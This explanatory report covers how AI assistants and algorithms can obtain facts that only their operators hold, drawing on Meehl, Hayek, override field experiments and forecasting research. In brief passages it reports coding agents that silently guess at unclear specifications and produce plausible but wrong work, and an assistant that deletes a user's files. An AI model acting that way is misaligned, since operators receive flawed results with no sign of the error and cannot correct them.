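# How AI assistants should obtain information that only their operators hold

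## What an assistant cannot know without asking

An AI assistant is a program, now usually a large language model with tools, that does work a person describes in ordinary language. It can draw on its training, the request, and any files and systems it can open. Often none of these contains the fact that determines whether the result is right.

Suppose a finance manager asks an assistant for a report on third-quarter sales. The firm's financial year begins on 1 February, so its third quarter runs from August to October, but nobody has written this down because everyone at the firm knows it. The assistant adds up July, August and September from the sales table, compares the total with last year's and draws the charts. The arithmetic is correct, and the totals look about right because two of the three months overlap, but the report covers the wrong quarter.

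Such a report contains no sign of trouble. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in coding agents, which are language models that carry out a programming task over many steps. When a specification is unclear, the agents make a confident assumption and produce plausible but incorrect work, with no error message or hedge.

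### Private information and the operator

The start of the financial year is *private information*, meaning something that bears on the right answer and that the operator knows but the assistant or algorithm does not use. The *operator* is the person or organisation that directs the assistant in a task and holds facts the assistant lacks. Private information need not be secret; the manager would happily have mentioned the date. A fact can also stop being private, as the date does once the assistant reads a finance handbook that gives it. Preferences and limits, such as a dislike of pie charts or a budget ceiling, can be private information too.

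Some AI developers use "operator" more narrowly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses the word only for those who build products on the company's platform, and calls the people who talk to those products "users". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a comparable document, uses "developers" and "users" instead. This report counts both developers and users as operators, though they may well hold different facts. For example, a shop that deploys a chatbot knows its returns policy, while the customer knows what is wrong with the shoes.

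An assistant can also go wrong because it does not know something about the world, which calls for a different remedy. One risk OpenAI lists is execution errors, where the model understands the task but still gets it wrong, for instance by giving an incorrect dose of a medicine. Better training or a reference work might help, but asking the patient for the correct dose would not, because the patient came to find out. OpenAI lists misunderstood tasks separately, with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. This assistant lacks knowledge of the user's situation, which a more capable model might guess better but could not look up. Asking the operator helps only with this second kind of ignorance. The two kinds do mix in practice (the right dose may depend on a body weight that only the patient knows), so it helps to ask who could supply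 each missing piece of information.

### The broken leg

The problem is older than language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on whether experts or formulas make better forecasts about people. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells its most famous example. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg rightly lowers the forecast to near zero, but the table still gives 90%.

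Meehl is famous for the broken-leg example, but his book's main finding was that statistical prediction would never do worse than expert judgement on questions with a short list of possible answers. Later evidence has mostly supported this. Recht cites a meta-analysis of 136 predictions in which mechanical rules beat the experts by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of cases and came within about five points of them in another 48%. The experts were substantially better in less than 6%. But Meehl gave both sides the same data, so his comparison doesn't cover cases where only the expert knows about the broken leg.

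Recht's explanation of the result shows why this matters. Let *x* stand for the recorded data on a case, *p* for the forecast and *y* for what happens. A scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*) grades each forecast, and the forecaster's overall mark is the average over all *N* cases:

(1/*N*) Σ *S*(*pᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

When cases are grouped by *x*, nothing distinguishes the cases within a group, so the best forecast depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A good formula computes this forecast, and an expert who knows only *x* cannot do better on average. If the expert also knows a fact *z* that the formula lacks, *z* splits each group into smaller ones. The best forecast from *x* and *z* together is, on average, at least as good as the best forecast from *x* alone. The argument for using the formula is therefore also an argument for adding *z*, such as the broken leg, to its inputs.

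Knowing about the broken leg is not a reason to let someone take over the forecasting. Suppose Glotz breaks a leg on one Friday in a hundred, and a colleague who corrects the table on that Friday also corrects it on five ordinary Fridays because of a baseless hunch. The colleague gains one correct forecast on the Friday of the broken leg. On the other five, the table would have been right about four and a half times on average and the colleague about half a time, so the corrections lose four correct forecasts there and three overall. Meehl anticipated this problem. Recht quotes him as saying that once a clinician has arrived at a guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". Finding out how people actually behave when they may overwrite a formula takes experiments.

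Adding such information to the formula is difficult in practice because an actuarial table has no column for broken legs, and perhaps no past cases from which to estimate their effect. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) builds an economic model around this limitation. The algorithm in the model takes the same fixed inputs for everybody, whereas a person can explain unusual circumstances to a human evaluator in conversation. If a patient mentions fasting, for example, the evaluator can interpret "dizziness" differently. In the model, someone who wants an accurate evaluation is still mostly better off with an algorithm that sees more characteristics than the human does. As the number of characteristics grows, the expected benefit of choosing which ones to mention shrinks toward zero. If the human sees 10% of the characteristics and the algorithm 90%, fourteen characteristics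 are enough for the algorithm to do better, under mild conditions on the payoffs.

The result depends on the assumption that the person cannot tell beforehand which of the unusual characteristics matter. That seems wrong for the quarterly report. Iakovlev and Liang show that the conclusion can fail when the person does know, or when the relevant facts are few enough to disclose completely. The finance manager knows that the start of the financial year matters to a quarterly total, and it is a single date. Iakovlev and Liang's model is better read as a warning against collecting context indiscriminately. Extra facts are useful when the operator or the assistant can pick out the ones that change the answer.

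A language model is also less restricted to a fixed set of inputs. It can accept "he has a broken leg" as a plain sentence, without a column for it, and it has presumably learned from its training text that people with broken legs tend to stay at home. It may still give that fact too much or too little weight.

### The man on the spot

Nine years before Meehl's book, the economist Friedrich Hayek made a related point about whole economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that besides scientific knowledge there is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and that practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else in this respect. He gave everyday examples, such as a machine that stands partly idle, a surplus stock that could bridge an interruption in supplies, and a shipper who makes a living from the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers.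 Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central planner as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek concluded that planners must leave decisions that depend on local knowledge to the "man on the spot". For AI assistants, this would mean letting the operator overrule the output, but only part of his argument applies to them. He objected partly that local knowledge cannot reach a planner in statistical form, which is not a problem for an operator who can write to a language model in sentences. He also argued that there is too much local knowledge, and too little time, to send it all to a central board and wait for orders. This still applies to a busy operator, who cannot answer everything an assistant could ask.

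Hayek's essay also allows an alternative to handing over the decision. Others can use a person's special knowledge, he wrote, only if they leave the decisions that depend on it to that person or make them with the person's "active coöperation". His account of prices describes cooperation that takes very little communication. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know why, because a higher price conveys the one thing they must act on. The manager's "our year starts in February" similarly gives the assistant the one detail it needs without the accounting history behind it.

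The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi spent much of his later work on things that people know but cannot put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of it. Doctors learn at the bedside to recognise a disease in a way no textbook teaches, and almost any verbal description of a friend's face would fit millions of strangers. The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (2009 reissue).

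An assistant will therefore get poor answers to some questions even from a willing and knowledgeable operator. An editor may recognise at once that a paragraph has the wrong tone for the magazine but be unable to say what the right tone is. Polanyi thought that attention to the details could make some of this knowledge explicit. He described how the British police had witnesses build a likeness by picking eyes, lips and chins from a file of 550 facial features. People can often choose what they cannot describe, although the composite was still only one clue among others.

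Much of what operators leave out is easy to say but never comes up. Askell and Carlsmith call such unstated standards "background desiderata", which a user might not mention even when asked to spell out the goal. Their example is a programmer who would rather the assistant did not switch to another programming language. The programmer could answer a direct question about this instantly, but a general "anything else I should know?" probably would not bring it out.

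### Kinds of gap

Researchers who test assistants have sorted the gaps in two ways. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort them by content. They examined failures on 33 office tasks set in a simulated software company and derived four categories from the kinds of missing information that had made agents fail or diverge. The last column below applies each category to the sales report.

| Content | What is unclear | Example from Pu and colleagues | In the sales report |
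|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary": for whom, and how long? | A page for the board or a full breakdown? |
| Constraint | Rules, thresholds and limits | "List top customers": by revenue or by count? | Do refunds reduce sales? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset": which one, and where? | Which of two sales tables is current? |
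| Context | Jargon, business logic, unspoken requirements | "Send the report to the team": which team? | What does "quarter" mean in this firm? |

Elfeki and colleagues sort gaps in a task's information into three forms. Information can be *missing*, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database doesn't say how short a quick stop is. It can be *ambiguous*, as when a request filters for "countries in the Middle East" and different users would include different countries. It can also be *contradictory*, as when a request for statistics about schools in northern California then names schools in the south. Of the 1,131 gaps in their collection, 42% are missing, 36% ambiguous and 22% contradictory. Human annotators deliberately added these gaps to the tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often each form occurs in ordinary work.

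A gap can be classified under both schemes. The financial year is a gap in context under the content scheme, and under the form scheme it could be called missing (no start date) or ambiguous ("quarter" has two readings). The line between missing and ambiguous is generally unclear. Pu and colleagues call a request ambiguous if it allows several complete answers, and treat information as missing if the request cannot be carried out without it, but "quick pit stops" could fit either description.

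The form a gap takes matters mainly because it affects how easily an assistant notices it. Contradictions are often in the text of the request, while a missing threshold may become apparent only after the assistant has opened the database. Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident and incorrect assumption, but when they deleted the detail entirely, agents could sometimes see that something was missing.

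### How the information can arrive

Suppose the manager knows about the February start but the assistant does not. The manager can *override* the output, meaning replace or change it directly, with or without giving a reason. In the sales report, the manager might type the correct total over the wrong one. This is quick and doesn't require the software to do anything, but the growth rate and charts are still based on the old months. Unless the manager gives the reason, the assistant also learns nothing it could use next quarter.

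The alternative is an *input channel*, any arranged way for a person to give the system the missing information so that it can work out the answer itself. For example, the manager might enter the start of the financial year in a settings field before any work begins. This takes little effort, but it only works for facts the designers foresaw.

The assistant could instead ask the manager and wait for an answer. Coding products already support this; Elfeki and colleagues mention a tool in Anthropic's Claude Code made for asking questions. According to Pu and colleagues, each question interrupts the person and delays the work, and too many questions reduce trust. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity, but they also consider needless questions on simple tasks a fault.

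The assistant can also go ahead on a *stated assumption*, a guess about a missing detail that it announces so that the operator can correct it. For example, it could write "quarters are calendar quarters" at the top of the report. Nobody has to wait, but the manager has to read the line, and the assistant has to redo the work if the guess was wrong. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists an OpenAI guideline that pairs this option with asking: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

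An override lets the person who knows the circumstances make the final judgement, as Hayek recommended. If the person instead reports the circumstances through an input channel, the system does the calculation, which is closer to what Meehl's evidence would suggest. Which works better plausibly depends on how well people can tell a decisive fact like Meehl's broken leg from a hunch, whether they can put what they know into words, and how much time and effort it takes to ask them.

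## What happens when people overwrite an algorithm's output

Several companies and public agencies have let staff overrule an algorithm in some cases but not in others, and researchers have compared the results. Most of these algorithms forecast demand, set prices or score risks, and few resemble a modern AI assistant. But a buyer who replaces a sales forecast with a new number is doing much the same thing as the finance manager who types a new total into the quarterly report, so the results are a reasonable guide to what happens when people override an assistant.

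### A mixed record

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a trial at a retailer of car replacement parts that had built a tool to flag products for removal from its shelves. Its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial ran for twelve months and covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The stores where it followed them were 5.77% less profitable.

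The buyers did much better with products that were new to the market, where their overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because the great majority of parts were mature or declining. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to use, but its manufacturer already knows something about demand, because car dealers buy parts directly from manufacturers for warranty repairs. The buyers talked to these manufacturers constantly.

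Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, found a similar split at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override it with deeper ones. Their first experiment, on 32,000 products, blocked only overrides that a company measure predicted would do badly, and profits rose. In the second, on 650,000 products, blocking every override reduced revenue and did not significantly change profit, while overrides that the same measure rated highly increased profit. The managers follow fashion trends that are hard to encode as data, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they choose a single discount for all countries, whereas the algorithm sets one for each, so an override can add the manager's knowledge of a trend but lose the algorithm's estimates of local demand.

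Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the summary of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz on radiologists who received AI predictions. The radiologists gained less from the predictions than they could have. The researchers conclude that, unless someone can correct the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence, cases should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

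Child protection provides some of the best evidence on the other side. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For one group of families, the workers could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's predicted risk of entering foster care within two years. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose scores the workers could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the county investigated no more families than before.

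The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The algorithm relied mainly on a family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. They also knew what went into the score, so they could tell which facts it was missing. Their meeting notes suggest that they used this knowledge. When they had the score, they wrote more often about custody and siblings. For children with higher scores, they used more words such as "new" and "prior", which compare the current report with the family's history.

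This is strong evidence that people with private information can make good use of an algorithm, but weaker evidence that they do better than the algorithm alone. The trial had no group in which the decision to investigate depended only on the score, because state law requires some allegations to be investigated whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated that group's results under assumptions that favour the algorithm. For example, they assumed that skipping the investigation would not have harmed children whom workers investigated but the algorithm would have passed over. Workers with scores still did better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

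In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of expertise among college advisors at Georgia State University. An earlier trial there had raised grades and graduation rates by combining an early-warning algorithm with specially trained advisors. The advisors logged more than 5,000 meetings, choosing from 20 interventions such as sending a student to an instructor or to career counselling. The researchers tested whether these choices were still related to students' later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. Five kinds of intervention were, and from this the researchers estimate that about two in three of the advisors' interventions were plausibly targeted using knowledge the algorithm lacked. The advisors' notes mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career goals.

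Advisors who use outside knowledge to help students will pass this test, but passing it does not prove that the knowledge helped. Schechtman and colleagues show that no analysis of observational data alone could prove it. They also had no record of the risk predictions the advisors had seen.

In the successful cases, people had a particular source of information that the algorithm lacked, such as a supplier's early orders, that morning's allegation or a conversation with the student. With an established car part, the algorithm already had a long sales record and the buyers had little to add. Unlike the buyers, the social workers and advisors were making their own decisions with a risk score as one input, not replacing a finished answer, so their success is weaker evidence about overrides than it first appears.

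### Averaging when one should correct

Occasional private information would be enough to make overrides worthwhile if people overrode only when they had some. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to do something else. They make their own prediction, look at the algorithm's, and settle somewhere between the two:

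final answer = *w* × own prediction + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's prediction

People use about the same weight *w* in every case, whether or not they know something useful about it. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice weighting. For example, someone who weights an actuarial table and their own judgment equally would put Professor Glotz's chance of going to the movies with a broken leg at about 45%, halfway between the table's 90% and the obvious answer of zero.

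In their first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. To see what averaging does in such a task, take an invented case in which demand depends on one feature that the algorithm uses and another that only the participant can see:

expected demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature

Suppose that two products each have a public feature of 50, so the algorithm predicts 131 + 80 = 211 for both. The private feature is 100 for the first product, which adds 75 units of demand, and 4 for the second, which adds 3. Suppose also that the participant's guesses are both 24 units too low, and that the participant averages each guess with the algorithm's prediction.

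| | Private feature = 100 | Private feature = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demand | 286 | 214 |
| Algorithm's prediction | 211 | 211 |
| Participant's own guess | 262 | 190 |
| Average of the two | 236.5 | 200.5 |
| Error of the algorithm alone | 75 | 3 |
| Error of the average | 49.5 | 13.5 |

For the first product, averaging improves on the algorithm but discards most of what the participant knows, since the unaided guess of 262 was closer. For the second, the participant has almost nothing to add, and averaging makes a nearly perfect prediction worse. The two errors total 63 units, compared with 27 if the participant had kept the guess for the first product and the algorithm's figure for the second. Keeping the 211 and adding an estimate of the private feature's effect would be better still, and one of the researchers' later remedies has people do roughly this.

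Participants in the experiment leaned towards a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. So the same person can trust an algorithm too much on some predictions and too little on others. General advice to trust it more, or less, would change *w*, which would improve some predictions and worsen others.

Outside the laboratory, people do change how much they rely on a system. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was moving to an AI forecasting system, and ran two laboratory experiments. Managers made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, which seems sensible. They also reacted more strongly to errors when the system was labelled "AI", even if it performed the same as a conventional model. A manager can't learn from the track record or the label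 whether this week's forecast is missing something, such as a strike at a supplier.

People can also mistake a good story for useful private information. In two experiments reported in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal gave forecasters the average increase in sales from past promotions, together with other information of little or unknown value. The forecasters misinterpreted the extra information, and it drew them away from the average. In the paper's illustration, past promotions have raised sales by 50% on average, but a forecaster who hears that a celebrity will front the next one predicts 80%. The forecaster probably sees the celebrity as the same kind of information as a broken leg, but nobody has data on how celebrities affect sales, and some of the past promotions may have had celebrities too, in which case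 the 50% already includes part of the effect.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The second mistake in the celebrity example is adding something that the baseline already reflects. Economists call this kind of mistake *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when both rest partly on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how correlation neglect affects someone who receives an AI recommendation.

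One of their examples shows why the mistake is tempting. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken alone, raises the chance of disease to about 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both read the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%, while a doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would be 83% sure.

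Amin and colleagues measure this redundancy with an *overlap coefficient*, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has:

*λ* = (facts used by both) / (all facts used by the AI)

A small calculation shows what follows from it. Treat every fact as an equally noisy reading of the truth, with an error variance of 1, and ignore any prior knowledge. The average of *n* different facts then has an expected squared error of 1/*n*. A doctor with ten facts has an error of 0.100. An AI uses five facts, four of which the doctor already has, so *λ* is 0.8. Pooled correctly, they have eleven different facts and an error of 0.091. But a doctor who counts the AI's output as five new facts gives the four shared ones double weight, and the error becomes

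(4 × 2² + 7 × 1²) / 15² = 0.102

This is slightly worse than ignoring the AI, even though the AI contributed something new. If the AI instead uses ten facts, eight of them shared, the overlap is still 0.8, but the doctor's error falls to 0.090, and the AI helps despite the double-counting.

The full model shows the same pattern. With little overlap, even people who double-count benefit from an AI recommendation. With moderate overlap, a recommendation improves their decisions if the AI is strong but worsens them if it is weak. With high overlap, the recommendation never helps, and it is best to let either the person or the AI decide alone. Amin and colleagues also argue that a more capable AI drawing on the same sources will have about as much overlap as its predecessor, because it picks up new and redundant facts in roughly constant proportion. A better model therefore does not remove the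 problem, although access to a different kind of data might change it.

The radiologists made this mistake by ignoring the correlation between the AI's predictions and their own information. They also made a mistake that had the opposite effect, giving the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found a similar under-reaction when people checked facts with AI help, and traced it more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to distrust of the AI. Their best policy lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to people along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

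Correlation neglect is hard to avoid when people cannot see what information an algorithm has already used. A planner is right to lower a forecast because of bad weather if the model had no weather data, and wrong if it did. The social workers in Colorado had less of this problem because they knew the score covered a family's history and left out the new allegation.

### When overriding pays

The best case for overriding comes from a later experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele compared products whose demand forecasts the company's merchants could change with products left to automation. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and the changes raised profits by 4.92% on average.

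In the *Web Appendix* to the paper, Kesavan and colleagues work out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let *η* be the amount that the merchant adds or subtracts. The error after the adjustment is *ε* + *η*, and its variance is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

Without the merchant, the variance would be var(*ε*). The adjustment therefore reduces it only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

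cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½ var(*η*)

The covariance has to be negative because a useful adjustment lowers forecasts that are too high and raises those that are too low. The half is there because an adjustment in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the error. If a forecast for one product is 10 units too high, taking off less than 20 improves it, but taking off exactly 20 leaves it 10 too low, which is no better than before. Someone who adjusts at random has a covariance of zero and adds var(*η*) as noise. Merchants with private information can also fail the test if they mix it with enough guesswork or overreact to it.

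The spare-parts merchants passed comfortably. Their adjustments had a variance of 2,361.16, so the covariance had to be below −1,180.58, and it was −2,064.82. The net change in the variance of the error was

2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48

For every 10 units by which merchants moved a forecast, the algorithm had been wrong by almost 9 units in the opposite direction on average. Merchants can also improve a forecast by removing a steady bias, which they can find from past errors without any private information. Kesavan and colleagues rule this out as the main explanation because the merchants shifted the average forecast by only 0.32 units.

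The tenth of products with the highest gross margin accounted for 66% of the total profit gain from overrides, and the top fifth for 97%. Overrides lost money on some products with low to middling margins. Forecast accuracy again improved more for new products. A scaled measure of squared forecast error fell from 5.98 to 2.35 for the 521 products in their growth stage but stayed at about 2.25 for established ones. Profits also improved more on products from large suppliers, although forecasts for those products did not improve more than the others, so a larger gain in profit evidently does not require a larger gain in accuracy.

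The merchants do not seem to have been very selective. They changed the forecasts for 82% of established high-margin products and 79% of established low-margin ones, but only the high-margin products became more profitable as a result. This roughly fits Balakrishnan and colleagues' theory, although the merchants made larger changes to the high-margin forecasts.

The merchants edited a demand forecast, which an inventory algorithm then used to work out stock levels, and they did not set the final order themselves. In the sales report, this would be like correcting the monthly figures and letting the assistant redo the total, growth rate and charts. The buyers in the 2020 experiment, by contrast, vetoed the tool's final decision on whether to keep a product, and profits fell. The two experiments also involved different decisions and different tools, and nobody has compared the two kinds of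 override in the same setting, so what people were allowed to change may not explain the opposite results.

### Reasons to keep the override anyway

People may refuse to use an algorithm if they cannot change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could rely on a statistical model or on their own judgement, and they earned more for accurate answers. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentile points and 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions.

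These participants had no private information, because the model used the same nine facts about each student that they saw. Their adjustments were therefore unlikely to help, but they were small, averaging 4.71 points for those with the 10-point limit. People who could adjust the model were more accurate than those who could not, because fewer of them abandoned it for their own, much worse guesses. In a later study, the size of the permitted change had little effect on how many people accepted the model. This is a good argument for offering some control, but it supports a tightly limited override just as well as a free one. Researchers disagree about how widespread reluctance to use algorithms is. *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The argument for offering control is also weaker for operators who have already chosen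 to hand their work to an assistant.

Safety is a better reason. Algorithms sometimes fail badly, and someone has to be able to stop a wrong output before it does damage. Huelden and colleagues say one purpose of Zalando's overrides is to protect against a flawed optimisation, alongside automatic limits on how far a price can move in a week. The Colorado county trained its workers with the example of a child who has no history with the agency but is the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The score would probably be low, but the law requires an investigation anyway. An average over ordinary months may largely miss the value of this protection, so an override that costs a little profit in normal times could still be worth having.

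Stopping an output takes less knowledge than replacing it, though. The finance manager who sees that the report covers the wrong months can hold it back without knowing the correct total. Replacing part of the output can be dangerous when a task has many steps, because later steps may depend on the one the person changed. London Business School's *The best decisions are not the best advice* describes a model of such tasks in which a person who usually follows an algorithm but occasionally departs from it can end up worse off than with no algorithm. The remedy in that model is to compute recommendations that already allow for departures. An assistant that can take new instructions can instead stop, hear what was wrong and replan the remaining steps.

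## Asking people for the missing information instead of a new answer

An algorithm can benefit from people's forecasts even when it forecasts better than they do. Ibrahim and Kim, in *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019), compared models for predicting how long operations at a hospital would take. Some used physicians' forecasts, some used only recorded data, and some combined the two. The combined models did best, so the physicians evidently knew something that wasn't in the data.

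When physicians forecast how long an operation will take, they combine what only they know with their own reading of the patient's record, which the algorithm already uses. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose instead asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that they have and it does not use. They call this answer a *private information adjustment* and the usual complete answer a *direct forecast*. For example, a surgeon who sees the algorithm's forecast of 90 minutes might say "add 20, because of something I noticed when I examined her".

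### Why the adjustment is more accurate

Suppose that the outcome is the sum of a public part *A*, which the algorithm can work out from its data, and a private part *B*, which depends on what only the person knows. People make some random error with each part, *e*₁ with the public part and *e*₂ with the private part. The two questions then produce

direct forecast = *A* + *B* + *e*₁ + *e*₂

adjustment = *B* + *e*₂

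To give a direct forecast, the person has to redo the algorithm's work, perhaps by judging a sales history by eye, and will do it slightly differently from one day to the next. The algorithm knows *A* and can subtract it from the direct forecast, but it cannot tell how much of the remaining *B* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ is *B*. The adjustment does not contain *e*₁, because the person does not have to redo the algorithm's work to give it.

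A good algorithm will also give a noisy answer less weight. Let *v* be the variance of the private part across cases, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the variances of the two errors, which are independent of each other and of *B*. If the person's answer contains noise with variance *s*, the best linear estimate of the private part has an expected squared error of *vs*/(*v* + *s*). The noise is *s*₁ + *s*₂ for a direct forecast but only *s*₂ for an adjustment. Subtracting one expected error from the other gives the advantage of asking for the adjustment:

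advantage = *v*²*s*₁ / [(*v* + *s*₂)(*v* + *s*₁ + *s*₂)]

The table shows invented cases in which the private part typically moves the outcome by 20 units, so *v* is 400. An algorithm that asked nobody would have an expected squared error of 400.

| Typical error on the public part | Typical error on the private part | Squared error with a direct forecast | Squared error with an adjustment | Advantage |
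|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 222 | 80 | 142 |
| 40 | 10 | 324 | 80 | 244 |
| 20 | 40 | 333 | 320 | 13 |
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The advantage of asking for the missing information grows when people use the public data more erratically. It shrinks when they have only a vague idea of what their private information is worth, because then neither question produces much useful information. It disappears when people use the public data with perfect consistency, even if they use it wrongly. If someone always gives last year's sales half the proper weight, the algorithm can learn this from past forecasts and correct for it.

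Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the advantage behaves in these ways in their stylised models. Their controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supported the predictions.

In the earlier demand example, the algorithm forecast 211 for both products. A participant who answered the adjustment question might report +60 for the product with the high private feature and 0 for the other. The forecasts would then be 271 and 211. Expected demand is 286 and 214, so the errors would total 18 units, compared with 63 for averaging and 27 for even a perfect choice between the participant's guess and the algorithm's figure. The adjustments are still too small, since +75 and +3 would have been exact, but the participant no longer has to estimate the 211 the algorithm had already calculated.

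### Getting people to use only what they alone know

People who have the final say can make the same separation in their heads with some help. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* shows that participants tend to average, then tests two remedies. In the second experiment, telling participants which features the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, although they still could not see how the algorithm combined them. With a list of features, a person can check whether the forecast already reflects a fact, such as the price, before acting on it.

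In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues steered participants towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, instead of weighing two predictions. Error fell by 34%. The 25% and 34% come from separate experiments, so comparing them shows only roughly how much better the later remedy is. The participants did nearly what Ibrahim and colleagues recommend, except that they still set the final number themselves. An override can therefore work fairly well if the person treats it as an adjustment to the algorithm's prediction.

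An AI assistant could adopt the first remedy with little effort by listing what it relied on. If it noted "sales table, calendar quarters, refunds excluded" on the sales report, the finance manager could spot the mistake without checking any totals.

### How much of the calculation to leave to the person

To answer the adjustment question, people still have to put a number on the effect of what they know. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, compared several ways of combining judgement with a forecasting model, some of which require less from people. The last column illustrates the methods with an invented example, in which a model predicts sales of 200 because its inputs leave out a promotion, and a planner who knows about the promotion expects 260. The example does not indicate which method is most accurate.

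| Method | What the planner supplies | What happens next | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental adjustment | A new figure after seeing the model's | The planner's figure stands | 260 |
| Quantitative correction | A forecast | A formula removes the planner's usual bias, here 10% too high | 236 |
| Forecast combination | A forecast | A formula averages it with the model's | 230 |
| Judgement as a model input | A forecast | The model treats it as one more variable and learns its weight, here 30% | 218 |
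| Integrative Judgment Learning | An estimate of how strong the event is | The model learns what events of that strength add, here 25% | 250 |
| Human-Guided Learning | Only the fact that there is an event | The model learns what such events add, here 20% | 240 |

Brau and colleagues introduced Human-Guided Learning, in which an algorithm learns by repeatedly adjusting linear weights on the human input and on its own predictions. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, it was more accurate than the first four methods in the table. It performed about as well as Integrative Judgment Learning and was more accurate in some circumstances. The field data covered more than three million events at a partner firm, according to a summary from the University of Arkansas.

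So the planners could help a great deal just by telling the model that a promotion was coming. The model was better placed to estimate the promotion's effect, because it could compare many earlier promotions. Dividing the work this way also avoids the mistake in the celebrity example, because nobody has to guess the size of the effect.

However, the method depends on a history of similar events. If a supplier goes on strike for the first time, the model has no past cases from which to learn how much to subtract for a "strike" flag. Somebody then has to estimate the size of the effect, so Ibrahim and colleagues' question seems better. A sensible system would probably ask only for the fact when it has data on similar events, and ask for an estimate when it does not.

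### Testing whether the person knows anything extra

These methods are worth the person's time only if the person knows something useful that the algorithm lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) develops a test for this. If two patients have identical chest X-rays but only one has a collapsed lung, an algorithm that uses only X-rays must give both the same answer. A doctor who can tell many such pairs apart better than chance must have information that the X-rays do not capture, perhaps from examining the patients.

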